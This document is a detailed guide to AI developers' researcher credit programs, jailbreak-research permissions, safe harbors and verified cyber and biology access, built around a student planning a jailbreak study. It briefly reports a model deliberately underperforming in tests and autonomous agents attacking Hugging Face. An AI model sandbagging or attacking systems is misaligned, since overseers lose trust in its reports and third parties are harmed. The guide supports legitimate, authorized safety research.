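# Vetted-researcher access programs and usage-policy exemptions at AI developers

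## The access and permissions a researcher may need

A researcher access program gives selected outsiders free, early or less restricted use of an AI developer's models. A usage-policy exemption lets a named person or account do what the developer's rules otherwise forbid. A researcher who has one does not automatically get the other, and researchers who plan a project around an access program sometimes need the exemption more.

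Suppose a doctoral student wants to measure how often jailbreaks succeed against a closed model and publish the figure. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a model produce what its safeguards exist to prevent. A closed model is one whose developer does not publish its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior), so she cannot run it on her own machine. She has to use the developer's service, most likely through an application programming interface (API), which lets her software send thousands of prompts and record the answers. Her study is a form of red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm.

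A researcher may face two obstacles, the developer's usage policy and its safeguard classifier. The policy sets rules for what people may do with the developer's models. The classifier is a separate model that screens requests or outputs and can block them immediately. Being blocked by the classifier does not mean that a researcher has broken the policy, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* includes a sentence to that effect. A prompt that gets past every filter, such as a successful jailbreak, may still break the policy.

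### What the student needs

A researcher may need access to the model, money to pay for it, a version that isn't available to the public, permission to attempt jailbreaks, assurance that their account won't be banned for those attempts, protection from legal claims, and freedom to publish. A developer can grant any of these without the rest.

Anyone in a supported country can open an account and buy API access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, without contacting the company first, according to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). The program only provides API credits, for work on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority, so a student with her own grant would not need it. OpenAI's credits likewise apply to its publicly available models, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*.

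Whether a researcher needs a special version of a model depends on her question. If she wants to measure the jailbreak rate of the public product, the released model is the right one to test. She would need more to learn what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, or to find a weakness before launch. As OpenAI describes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it has given some outside testers early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved before its release, and "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, even a harmful one. Several organizations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and OpenAI says this helped expose cases where a model underperformed on purpose. Anthropic shares its nonpublic models only through a very small number of testing partnerships, not through the credit program. A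 researcher may also need an old version, for instance to check whether an update made jailbreaks harder, and in special cases Anthropic provides paid access to models it has retired.

Anthropic forbids users to intentionally bypass its products' guardrails "without prior authorization", and gives jailbreaking as an example. Researchers who win credits are not exempt. The company points jailbreak researchers to two other routes. Those already collaborating closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to start an internal approval process, after which Anthropic labels the account. Everyone else can apply to the model safety bug bounty, which pays for reports of flaws.

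In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford policy brief, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) wrote that company policies do not allow researchers to jailbreak systems like ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to national security. This overstates the restriction in Anthropic's current wording, which allows for authorization, though the exception is narrow. A student who knows nobody at the company has no one to start the approval for her. The bounty, as Klyman and colleagues describe it, rewards "novel, universal jailbreak attacks" in a few high-risk fields, so it would not reward a study of how often familiar jailbreaks work on ordinary prohibited requests.

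A researcher who runs a jailbreak study without permission risks losing her account. Anthropic acts when an organization's prompts reach certain "violation rate thresholds", which it does not quantify. Nearly every prompt in a jailbreak study is an attempted violation, so such a study is close to the worst case for this measure. The company may warn the researcher, slow or limit her access, suspend her account or close it permanently. She may not continue under a new account, because evading a ban is also a violation. Losing the account partway through would also damage the measurement, because her published rate would cover only the prompts that ran, and the unsent ones may differ from them.

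An approved label should spare her that. Anthropic does not specify whether the label also relaxes the classifiers, which matters a good deal for this study because it determines what she is measuring. If the classifiers stay on, she is testing the model and its filters together, as an attacker would face them, rather than how well the model itself resists. Both results are valid, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will be badly misled about how safe the product is.

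Researchers in the United States also worry about legal liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which restricts the circumvention of technical controls. In an April 2023 version of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, OpenAI promised to treat good-faith vulnerability research as authorized under the CFAA, to bring no DMCA claim over circumvention, and to waive, on a limited basis, any of its own terms that would interfere with the work. In return, researchers had to keep the details of a vulnerability confidential until OpenAI's security team authorized their release, which could delay a paper. OpenAI aimed to give that authorization within 90 days.

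Promises of this kind mostly cover conventional security flaws, such as unauthorized access to someone's account. Klyman and colleagues examined seven developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research on AI safety. They report that OpenAI, in response to an early draft of their work, widened its safe harbor to "model issues research" and, in limited cases, to academic research on model safety, though the boundaries remain somewhat unclear. They propose that every developer publicly commit not to sue or suspend researchers who follow stated rules of good faith.

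The likelihood of a lawsuit is hard to estimate. The brief's examples are security researchers who were targeted under the CFAA, and OpenAI's argument, in its dispute with the *New York Times*, that the newspaper's research on ChatGPT amounted to hacking. Neither involves a developer suing an academic over a jailbreak study. For the student, account suspension seems the more immediate risk. The legal question can still stop her before she begins, because some research organizations run legal or institutional reviews, and terms of service that forbid the work may deter the reviewers.

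Of the access and permissions a researcher may need, freedom to publish is the only one that basic routes, such as a paid account, handle well. A student who tests a released model through a paid account does not sign the non-disclosure agreement that OpenAI requires of its contracted assessors. Those assessors must also submit their text for approval before publication.

### The routes and what they grant

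Researchers get access to closed models through seven main routes, five of which need defining. A red-teaming network is a pool of outside experts whom the developer asks to test its models. Early access means using a model before its release. With verified access, users face fewer automatic blocks because the developer has checked their identity and purpose. A contracted assessor is an outside organization that evaluates a model under an agreement with the developer. An embedded evaluator works with the developer's internal systems, documents and staff.

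| Route | Models | Money | Rules or filters relaxed | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid account | Public | None | None | Usual enforcement |
| Credit program | Public | API credits | None at Anthropic | Approved topic |
| Bug bounty | Mainly released products | Rewards | For tests in scope | Developer sets the scope |
| Red-teaming network or early access | Often unreleased | Varies | Varies | Developer selects testers |
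| Verified access | Public | None | Some filters, in named fields | Check of user and purpose |
| Contracted assessor | Early or less restricted | Pay or credits | As agreed | Non-disclosure, prior approval |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal | Varies | As agreed | Agreed scope, redactions |

The table has no column for legal protection because that usually comes from a disclosure policy like OpenAI's or the terms of an individual contract. A researcher who has secured one of these routes should still check separately for legal protection.

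The student will probably have to combine a paid account or credit grant, which gives her access to the model, with written authorization from the developer. A bounty program can authorize a narrower project, but not every program will accept hers. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026); the company instead runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risk, and invites researchers to apply when one opens.

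Early access would suit a researcher who wants to compare a model before and after release. Under OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), participants could use the forthcoming models only for safety research and could not share their access. OpenAI also reserved the right to review their prompts and end their access, which makes the program a poor fit for a thesis chapter that needs the same model to be available a month later.

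Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, which give approved users "adjusted safeguards". These help a penetration tester or a virologist whose legitimate work repeatedly triggers the classifiers. The student's case is nearly the opposite, because she is studying how to get past the safeguards. If Anthropic loosens a filter for her in one field, that does not authorize her to attack the others.

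Contracted assessors and embedded evaluators see far more than the student with her paid account and few thousand prompts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what its embedded assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation: model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible. In exchange, assessors and evaluators give up some control over what they publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The student could publish all her results. Her findings would be much narrower, but a skeptical reader with an account and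 the same authorization could check them.

### How the routes developed

Outside testing was at first by invitation. From the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints before release, and by March 2024 METR, formerly ARC Evals, had worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. These arrangements did little for uninvited researchers. In July 2023 many prominent AI companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates, who found the protection on offer inadequate, signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor. That December, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply for early use of the company's next models. By November 2026 Anthropic's usage policy included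 verified access through the two programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Embedded evaluators arrived the same autumn, after an attack by OpenAI's autonomous agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, alarmed the field. On October 15 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's pilot assessors. Safety researchers soon objected, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that OpenAI's version was much narrower than the employee-like access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

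## Applying for research credits

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer outside researchers API credit, usually $1,000 per grant. A student planning a jailbreak study could apply to either or both. But an application can take months, and a first version of her experiment might cost only a few hundred dollars, so she should estimate the cost of her study before deciding to wait for a grant.

### The credit programs

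OpenAI's Researcher Access Program is open to people with an active affiliation with an academic institution or another research organization, and to nonprofits seeking support for research rather than for their operations. A grant provides up to $1,000 in credits and lasts 12 months. OpenAI listed these terms online in June 2026. Reviewers assess whether a proposal fits the program's priorities and check that the applicant and institution are genuine. The company is especially interested in researchers with limited financial and institutional resources.

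As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* lists broad topics: alignment, fairness, misuse, the effects of AI on society and the economy, and how people interact with models. The portal where researchers submit proposals has a slightly different list, which in August still included robustness and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally). OpenAI also invites proposals on other subjects there. Both lists include red-teaming approaches under misuse. The student's topic therefore fits, although a grant would not exempt her from the usage policy.

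Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program covers only safety and alignment research, but its published terms set no affiliation requirement, so independent researchers can apply. Under the terms dated March 16, 2026, a successful applicant receives $1,000 in API credit, or more in rare cases. The credit cannot be used in the Claude web app or for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data). Anthropic recommends that a research program with several members apply from one account and divide the credit among them.

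Competition for Anthropic's grants is heavy. The company says it sometimes receives thousands of applications a week, and elsewhere on the same page it says thousands a month. Neither company's program description gives the number of grants awarded, so applicants can't estimate their chances.

Anthropic evaluates applications on the first Monday of each month, so nobody waits more than five weeks for a review. OpenAI reviews them in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants then wait another four to six weeks for the credit (the portal lists up to four weeks). Suppose the student applies to both companies on January 5, 2027, just after Anthropic's January review. Anthropic would consider her proposal on February 1, but OpenAI would not review it until March, and she might not receive OpenAI's credit until April or May.

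Google's Gemini Academic Program also gives API credits, and it explicitly accepts PhD students. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* asks for an academic affiliation, commits Google to a monthly review, and lists safety evaluations among the preferred topics. It doesn't state an amount, and Google can withdraw the credits at its discretion. Unlike OpenAI's grant, the program can also provide higher rate limits (caps on how much an account may send in a given time). The terms date from October 2025 at the latest, and Tech Dev Notes' *pages/gemini-for-research.txt* (2026), a mirror of Google's documentation, had the same wording in June 2026.

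### What $1,000 buys

Developers bill by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

Suppose the student makes 20,000 single-turn attempts, each with a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer. She sends 20 million tokens, which cost $80, and receives 10 million, which cost $200, for a total of $280. If she can wait for the answers, she can submit the prompts in batches at half price and pay $140.

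She also has to sort the answers into successes and failures. If she uses the same model to grade them, at 2,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens per answer, grading all 20,000 adds $180 at the ordinary price. The whole study would still cost less than half a grant.

Longer conversations are far more expensive. Many jailbreaks work gradually, over several turns, and the student's software has to resend the whole conversation each time so that the model can take the earlier turns into account. With the same prompt and answer lengths, she sends 1,000 tokens on the first turn, 2,500 on the second and 29,500 on the twentieth. In general, for *n* turns with prompts of *a* tokens and answers of *b* tokens, the total input is

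*a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 + *b* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

An attempt with 20 turns uses 305,000 input tokens, which cost $1.22, and 10,000 output tokens, which cost $0.20. The total is $1.42, so the grant pays for about 700 attempts. Because the input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, an attempt with 40 turns would cost $5.24, nearly four times as much.

Prompt caching reduces this cost considerably. Anthropic stores the part of the conversation it has already processed so that it can be read again at a lower price. On Opus 5.5, reading stored text costs $0.20 per million tokens, and storing new text costs $5, slightly more than ordinary input. With caching, a 20-turn attempt costs about $0.40 if each turn follows the last within five minutes, after which the cheaper kind of cache expires.

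| Design, on Claude Opus 5.5 | Cost per attempt | Attempts for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Single turn | $0.014 | about 71,400 |
| Single turn, in batches | $0.007 | about 142,900 |
| 20 turns, no caching | $1.42 | about 700 |
| 20 turns, with caching | $0.40 | about 2,480 |

Seven hundred attempts are enough to estimate one overall success rate. If the true rate were 10%, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way. But a jailbreak paper usually compares methods and kinds of request. Testing ten methods on seven kinds of prohibited request makes 70 combinations with ten attempts each, so one extra success would move a combination's rate by ten points. Without caching, the grant pays only for a pilot of that study.

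The choice of model also changes the budget. Claude Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as Opus 5.5, so the grant would cover about 350 uncached 20-turn attempts. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, costs one-fortieth as much at these prompt lengths, so it is useful for debugging the experiment, though its jailbreak rate may be a poor guide to a larger model's.

A student may also underestimate her token use if she relies on counts from older papers. Claude 4.7 and later models split text differently from most earlier Claude models, and Anthropic estimates that the same text now produces about 30% more tokens. If she copied her estimates from a paper on Claude Sonnet 4.6, she would run out of credit after about three-quarters of her planned attempts.

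For a single-turn study, a student with a modest budget would do better to pay and start immediately, as Anthropic suggests to applicants who cannot wait for the monthly review. A grant matters more to someone who needs long conversations or has no research money.

### Larger grants and free seats for scientists

Both companies spend more on people who use models to do science than on people who study the models. As of July 2026, Anthropic's AI for Science program offered up to $20,000 in credits over six months, required applicants to be affiliated with a research institution, and favored biology. In August, Anthropic raised the maximum to $50,000 per project, opened the program to other scientific fields, and said any researcher could apply. The largest AI for Science grant is now 50 times the usual safety grant. Some themed rounds have their own deadlines, such as Anthropic's call for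 rare-disease research, which closed on August 2.

The bigger grants come with more obligations. Under the rules Anthropic updated on August 25, 2026, applications undergo a biosecurity assessment to identify projects that could accelerate harmful uses. Recipients must take part in surveys and interviews and let the company use their names and photographs in its advertising. If a selected researcher does not answer the notification email within five business days, Anthropic may choose someone else. A jailbreak study would fit the program poorly, because the program is meant to support science done with Claude.

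A seat is one person's subscription to a developer's chat product and the tools that come with it. Anthropic's seats for scientists also include some API credit, so they could be useful to the student beyond the chat product and its tools. According to Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*, as of November 2026, a research group can have up to 25 seats for 12 months. Standard seats are free and Premium seats cost $15 a month. Each Standard seat adds $20 a month in API credit to a shared balance and each Premium seat adds $100, up to $500 a month for the group.

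A lab with five free seats would therefore get $100 a month, or $1,200 a year if it used every month's allowance. That is more than the External Researcher Access Program usually gives, and the applicant only has to prove eligibility. Five Premium seats, which cost $75 a month in total, would bring the lab the full $500. But the credit is issued monthly, and $100 pays for about 7,100 single-turn attempts on Opus 5.5, so the student would have to spread her 20,000 attempts over three months.

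The principal investigator who heads the research group must apply to Anthropic for the credits; a student cannot apply herself. The group must work in the natural sciences, mathematics, computer science, engineering or a related field. Anthropic reviews most applications within seven business days. For a computer science student whose supervisor is willing to apply, this may be the quickest way to get free API credit.

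Anthropic's terms, effective August 27, 2026, limit the promotional price to an initial 10,000 scientists and one plan per lab. After 12 months, the plan renews automatically at the current price. Anthropic may also end the discount if a lab doesn't use the plan for 90 days, and declined requests don't count as use. On a literal reading, a lab that sent only jailbreak attempts that were blocked could be considered inactive.

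OpenAI's equivalent is less suited to experiments on models. OpenAI launched the program on July 29, 2026, with 10,000 places that summer and a plan for 100,000 through 2027, according to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. An approved researcher got free access to the company's frontier models and could invite four collaborators from the same institution. By late November the offer had shrunk to three seats on ChatGPT Plus, an ordinary paid tier, for up to 12 months, under the terms in *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. The researcher keeps one seat and the other two go to collaborators, who may come from another academic institution.

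Only faculty and postdoctoral researchers can apply, and they need a publication from the past three years in an eligible science, mathematics or engineering field. According to *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, a University of Oklahoma notice on the earlier offer, students could join by invitation but could not apply independently, and new applicants would go on a waiting list. The published terms include a ChatGPT workspace but no API credit. A student could test a few jailbreaks there by hand, but running 20,000 prompts that way would be impractical.

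### Practical problems

Location alone can make a researcher ineligible. OpenAI accepts applicants only from countries where it supports its API. Anthropic does not provide API access where Claude is officially unavailable, so a researcher there cannot pay for access instead. AI for Science also excludes legal residents of nine countries, including China, Iran and Russia. Its rules do not define "legal resident", so a Chinese citizen doing a doctorate in Europe would have to establish where she counts as one.

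A researcher who changes jobs can lose her grant, because OpenAI issues credits to the account and institution in the approved application and will not transfer them. A student who graduates in June and starts a postdoctoral position elsewhere has to apply again from her new university and wait for another quarterly review. She would do well to run the part of her study that uses the most credits before she leaves.

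OpenAI's credits expire after a year, without extensions, and the company does not top up existing grants. Researchers who want more credits must submit a new application, in which they can report their progress. The year begins when OpenAI grants the credits, so a student who still needs approval from an ethics board may lose months of it. It would make sense to get that approval before applying. Anthropic's description of its $1,000 grant includes no expiry date.

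Rate limits may prevent even a researcher with enough credit from spending it quickly. OpenAI handles requests for higher limits separately from the grant. Recipients on its free tier must register a payment card, on which the company places a temporary $5 hold, before they can ask for an increase.

The limits can be severe for large projects. In *Rate Limit Increase for Academic Use*, a post on Google's developer forum, Singh described a plan to process about 6.3 billion tokens of historical records. The account could have only 3 million tokens waiting in the batch queue at a time, so the project would have needed about 2,100 successive batches. Singh had submitted Google's standard request form several times without a reply. A doctoral researcher at Harvard wrote in support that the same limit made such work essentially infeasible. Two forum complaints are not enough to tell how often Google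 ignores such requests. The student's study is much smaller, at 30 million tokens, but she should still check her account's limits before she sets a deadline, particularly if she plans to use batches.

OpenAI emails applicants after its quarterly review, but Anthropic notifies only those it approves. The applicants Anthropic rejects get no reasons, so they can't tell whether the company considered their topic a low priority, doubted their method or had too many applications. They may apply again once significant time has passed, but they would have to guess what to change. Anthropic promises to notify successful applicants promptly after each monthly evaluation, so those who have heard nothing by the middle of the month can probably assume they were rejected and look for other funding.

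## Getting permission for jailbreak research

A research grant from Anthropic or OpenAI does not include permission to jailbreak the company's models, and both companies tell applicants this. Anthropic applies its standard enforcement to grant holders and measures the violation rate across an organization, so everyone who shares an account contributes to it. OpenAI reminds funded researchers that they must still follow its usage policy. Researchers who think OpenAI warned or suspended them by mistake can appeal through its help center.

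An appeal is a poor substitute for permission because the student could file one only after a warning or suspension. She would also have to argue that OpenAI had made an error, which would be difficult if she had sent 20,000 prompts designed to break the policy.

Researchers have found many jailbreaks in closed models despite such rules. In a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that developers' terms often prohibit this research but companies enforce them to varying degrees. The student might therefore finish her study without trouble, but she would depend on the developer's tolerance throughout.

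### What an exemption can cover

An exemption can include permission under the contract, a label on the account, changes to the safeguard classifiers and a promise not to sue.

Under the contract, the developer accepts the agreed jailbreak attempts as legitimate use. This does not by itself change the automated monitoring, which could still flag thousands of harmful requests. A label marks the account as approved, but Anthropic does not explain how it treats labeled accounts. The label might prevent automatic suspensions altogether, or it might only inform the employee who reviews the case.

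Permission to attack a model doesn't necessarily make the attack easier. Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty may attack a free copy of its most advanced model, but that copy has the same classifiers as the public one, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Members of the Cyber Verification Program get adjusted safeguards but not permission to jailbreak.

A promise not to sue researchers may exclude jailbreak research. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, protects people who report technical flaws in its websites and applications, such as a way to run unauthorized commands on a database. It excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of models, so it would not legally protect a student's jailbreak study even if she had an approved and labeled account. Anthropic also reserves the sole right to decide whether a researcher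 acted in good faith.

Even a promise that covered her study might not protect her account. The Knight First Amendment Institute post therefore distinguishes a legal safe harbor, where a company agrees not to sue good-faith researchers, from a technical safe harbor, where it agrees not to suspend or otherwise restrict them.

A company's promise also does not bind prosecutors. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the CFAA, CyberScoop reports. That reduces the risk of criminal charges, but a company could still sue, and prosecutors might not regard a study of harmful answers as security research.

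| Arrangement at Anthropic | Permission to jailbreak | Classifiers | Promise not to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit grant | No | Unchanged | None published |
| Approval through an employee | As approved | Not specified | None published |
| Model safety bounty | On the bounty's copy of the model | Unchanged | None published |
| Cyber Verification Program | No | Adjusted for security work | None published |
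| Responsible disclosure policy | No | Unchanged | Technical flaws only |

### Anthropic's approval process

If the student already works closely with someone at Anthropic, approval through that employee best suits her study. The employee cannot grant the exemption alone, so an encouraging email from them is not enough. She should wait for confirmation that Anthropic has approved the study and labeled the account.

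Anthropic's description of the process includes no criteria, timetable or expiry date. The alternative for researchers without such a contact is the bounty, which covers only a set of harmful biological questions. Participants also need Anthropic's consent to reveal any jailbreak they find, which might prevent the student from publishing.

Anthropic also invites anyone who comes across a jailbreak to report it by email. This invitation does not authorize testing to find jailbreaks, though a student could easily read it that way.

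Anthropic has published more about its exceptions for governments. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (March 16, 2026) allows the company to write a contract that adapts its restrictions to an agency's mission and legal powers. Such a contract might, for example, allow a carefully selected agency to analyze foreign intelligence. The bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons design and domestic surveillance remain.

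In March these exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier in Anthropic's system for matching safeguards to a model's dangers. Anthropic's usage policy in force in late November still provides for government contracts but does not mention that limit, so it is unclear whether the newest models qualify.

When Anthropic considers a government exception, it looks at whether the model suits the proposed use and at the agency's legal authority, safeguards, willingness to stay in contact, and level of independent and democratic oversight. A university lab can't use the government route, but the student could organize her request around similar points. She could explain why she needs this model, describe how she will store harmful outputs, attach her ethics approval and offer regular contact during the tests. Anthropic may judge researchers by other standards, but these details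 would give an employee something concrete to submit.

### OpenAI's safe harbor

Articles about OpenAI may describe more protection for researchers than its current policy gives. The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2024 post reported that OpenAI had extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The current disclosure policy, which OpenAI updated on November 20, 2025, is much shorter and contains neither phrase. OpenAI now refers researchers to its bug bounty page for detailed rules.

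As of November 2025, OpenAI promised on that page to provide safe harbor for "model issues research conducted in accordance with this policy". It mentioned academic research on model safety there only when saying that it might offer payment "in some very limited cases". An academic therefore had the same protection as anyone else who studied model issues.

It is debatable whether that protection covers the student's study. OpenAI lists jailbreaks among its examples of model issues, so her work seems to fit the promise. The rules also authorize testing that complies with them, and they take precedence over other agreements where they conflict. On that reading, they would override the ban in the usage policy.

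But the same rules put jailbreaks "strictly out of scope" for the bounty. They require researchers to communicate about vulnerabilities through Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts the program, but forbid them to report jailbreaks there. OpenAI wants those reports on a separate form.

"Out of scope" probably refers to reports and rewards, because otherwise the promise to protect research on model issues would cover almost nothing. Still, the student would risk losing her account if she relied on this interpretation. A safe harbor might protect her only from legal action, and OpenAI's advice to grant holders makes no exception for people who follow the bounty rules.

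She should therefore ask OpenAI directly, although it is not obvious whom to ask. OpenAI's help page on reporting vulnerabilities refers researchers to the disclosure policy for instructions on requesting authorization, but the current policy contains none. The bounty page lists an email address for papers on model safety, which may be the best place to start.

### Rules at other developers

Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, used to allow "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" in its *Usage Guidelines*, provided that researchers reported any prohibited outputs immediately and used them only to document the results responsibly. Its *Usage Policy*, last updated in November 2024, now prohibits jailbreaking, with limited exceptions for research that Cohere specifically authorizes or that follows its disclosure policy for security research. Researchers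 whose safety studies fall outside the disclosure policy can write to Cohere's safety team, and they don't need to know an employee first, as they would at Anthropic.

SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), which makes the Grok models, has a stricter policy. The version that took effect on August 14, 2026 forbids jailbreaking and adversarial prompting (SpaceXSI, 2026). Only members of an official red team and people with the company's "official written consent" may circumvent its safeguards.

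xAI's consent to jailbreaking may not be enough, because an earlier version of its *Terms of Service* for businesses also barred customers from using tools to probe or benchmark its services. The student's study would produce a benchmark, so she should check whether the current terms keep that restriction and, if they do, ask for consent to both jailbreaking and benchmarking.

According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google's AI bounty excludes jailbreaks, though the company encourages people to report them. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes the company's rules for using generative AI and its rules for bounty hunters as "complementary", so a researcher has to read both. As of 2024, Meta's legal protections covered conventional security flaws but not broader safety research, and the company reserved the right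 to decide who was acting in good faith.

A researcher who uses a model through a cloud service may need permission from both the model's developer and the cloud provider, because the developer's permission would not necessarily bind the provider. Anthropic's usage policy applies to people who use Claude through cloud providers and resellers as well as to its direct customers. Microsoft has a code of conduct for all customers of its enterprise AI services, in addition to its general product terms.

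### One account for ten researchers

Anthropic advises a research program to apply through a single account. This makes it easier to divide credit, but it also means that one person's experiment can interrupt everyone's work.

Suppose ten researchers share an organization account and send 5,000 prompts each. Nine of them use Claude for ordinary research. The tenth is the student, and all her prompts are jailbreak attempts. If Anthropic counts every attempt as a violation, the organization's rate is

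5,000 / 50,000 = 10%.

If Anthropic counts only attempts that produce a harmful answer, and one in ten does, the rate is 1% rather than 10%. Anthropic refers to an organization's "prompt activity", which suggests that failed attempts count too, but it does not publish its method or the period over which it measures the rate. Without the threshold, the group can't calculate how close it is to a suspension, and it should not assume that 10% is acceptable just because most of its traffic is harmless.

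A suspension would cut off all ten researchers' access to Claude. If it lasted three weeks, the group would lose up to 30 researcher-weeks of access, 27 of them belonging to the nine people who had sent no adversarial prompts. The group would also be unable to spend the credit in the account.

Banned researchers could make matters worse by borrowing another lab's access. Anthropic forbids banned users to continue through an existing account and forbids other customers to give them access, so the lab that helps could lose its account too.

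The group could ask Anthropic to approve a separate organization account for the jailbreak study. The student should not open one without telling the company, because the usage policy prohibits creating multiple accounts to avoid detection. She should also ask whether suspending the approved account would affect the group's shared account. Until she has an answer, she should not run even a small pilot on the shared account, because a pilot also requires authorization.

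### What to get in writing

The student needs a written approval from someone with the authority to give it. Before she sends the first adversarial prompt, it should settle these points:

- Who may run the tests, from which account, on which models, between what dates and with roughly how many prompts. Approval for 20,000 attempts in the spring may not cover a follow-up study in the fall.
- Which attack methods and kinds of harmful request she may use. Some material should stay out of the study whatever the approval includes. Anthropic, for instance, reports any child sexual abuse material it detects to the authorities.
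- How the approval affects enforcement. She needs to know whether her attempts still count toward the violation threshold, whether someone will contact her before suspending the account, and whether her colleagues could lose access.
- Whether the classifiers stay on, and whether the developer will tell her if it changes them. If it strengthened a filter after 10,000 attempts, her overall success rate would combine results from two different systems.
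- What she may do with the answers. Anthropic requires prior authorization to train a model on Claude's outputs, so she would need to ask about this if she planned to train her own grading model on them.
- Whether the company promises not to sue, and whether the promise extends to her coauthors and university.
- What she may publish and when.

For the legal promise, she could start from the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* drafted by HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programs. A company that adopts it gives good-faith research on its own AI systems a limited exemption from terms that would interfere with that research. The company also agrees not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections. If someone else brings a legal action against the researcher, the company will, on request, take steps to make it known that the research was done in good faith.

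The statement does not mention account suspensions or changes to classifiers. The exemption from the terms arguably rules out a suspension for breaking them, but the student would be safer if the statement said so explicitly. She should also check the definition of good faith, which requires her to use what she learns primarily to promote security or safety. A study of how often familiar jailbreaks work should meet that condition if she reports the results to the developer.

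HackerOne (2026) launched the framework on January 20, 2026, and let each customer decide whether to adopt it. Anthropic is a customer but does not seem to have adopted the framework for its security bounty. In its May 7 policy, Anthropic excluded jailbreaks and kept its own narrower promise, and the AI safe harbor entry in HackerOne's record of that policy is blank. The student could still ask for the framework's wording to be included in her individual approval.

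A researcher should save dated copies of the approval and of every policy it refers to. Cohere and OpenAI have both changed the wording that researchers relied on in 2024, and a dispute could depend on which version applied when she ran a test. Anthropic's disclosure policy applies the old version to flaws that researchers reported before an update, but it makes no such commitment for jailbreak studies.

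If a developer does not reply, the student still has no permission. She could run her experiment on a model with published weights, on her own hardware, where no developer can suspend her account. She would need to check the model's license, and her results would be weak evidence of how well Claude or ChatGPT resists the same attacks. But she could finish her code and test her grading method while she waits.

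## Getting verified for cyber and biology work

Safeguards also block researchers who aren't trying to attack them. A malware analyst who asks a model how a virus hides may get a refusal, because a criminal could send the same request. Verified access can prevent some of these refusals, but she has to show the developer who she is, what she works on and how well she protects her account.

A developer can loosen the safeguard classifier around an ordinary model, or offer a variant trained to refuse less. OpenAI has done both. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, verified defenders could use the ordinary GPT-5.5 with "more precise safeguards". GPT-5.5-Cyber was a separate model for specialized work such as penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission).

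The analyst may still get refusals after she is approved. Filters outside the model can block or reroute her request, and the model itself can refuse it. OpenAI warns approved users about both.

An approval for cyber work relaxes only the cyber filters and, like a research credit, doesn't include permission to jailbreak the model.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran two cyber programs. Project Glasswing provided access to Claude Mythos, the company's most cyber-capable model family, to organizations that secure critical software. The original Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. Anthropic combined the two programs on October 6, as CNA reported, and every tier of the new program includes Mythos.

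The table shows the tiers as of early December, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to attack a system.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
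| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Suppose the analyst suspects a flaw in a widely used open-source program. She can use a generally available model to review the code and write a patch. If Claude blocks her when she tries to confirm the flaw, she can apply for Defense Access. Developing an exploit requires the Red Team tier, which she can't apply for on her own, however strong her record.

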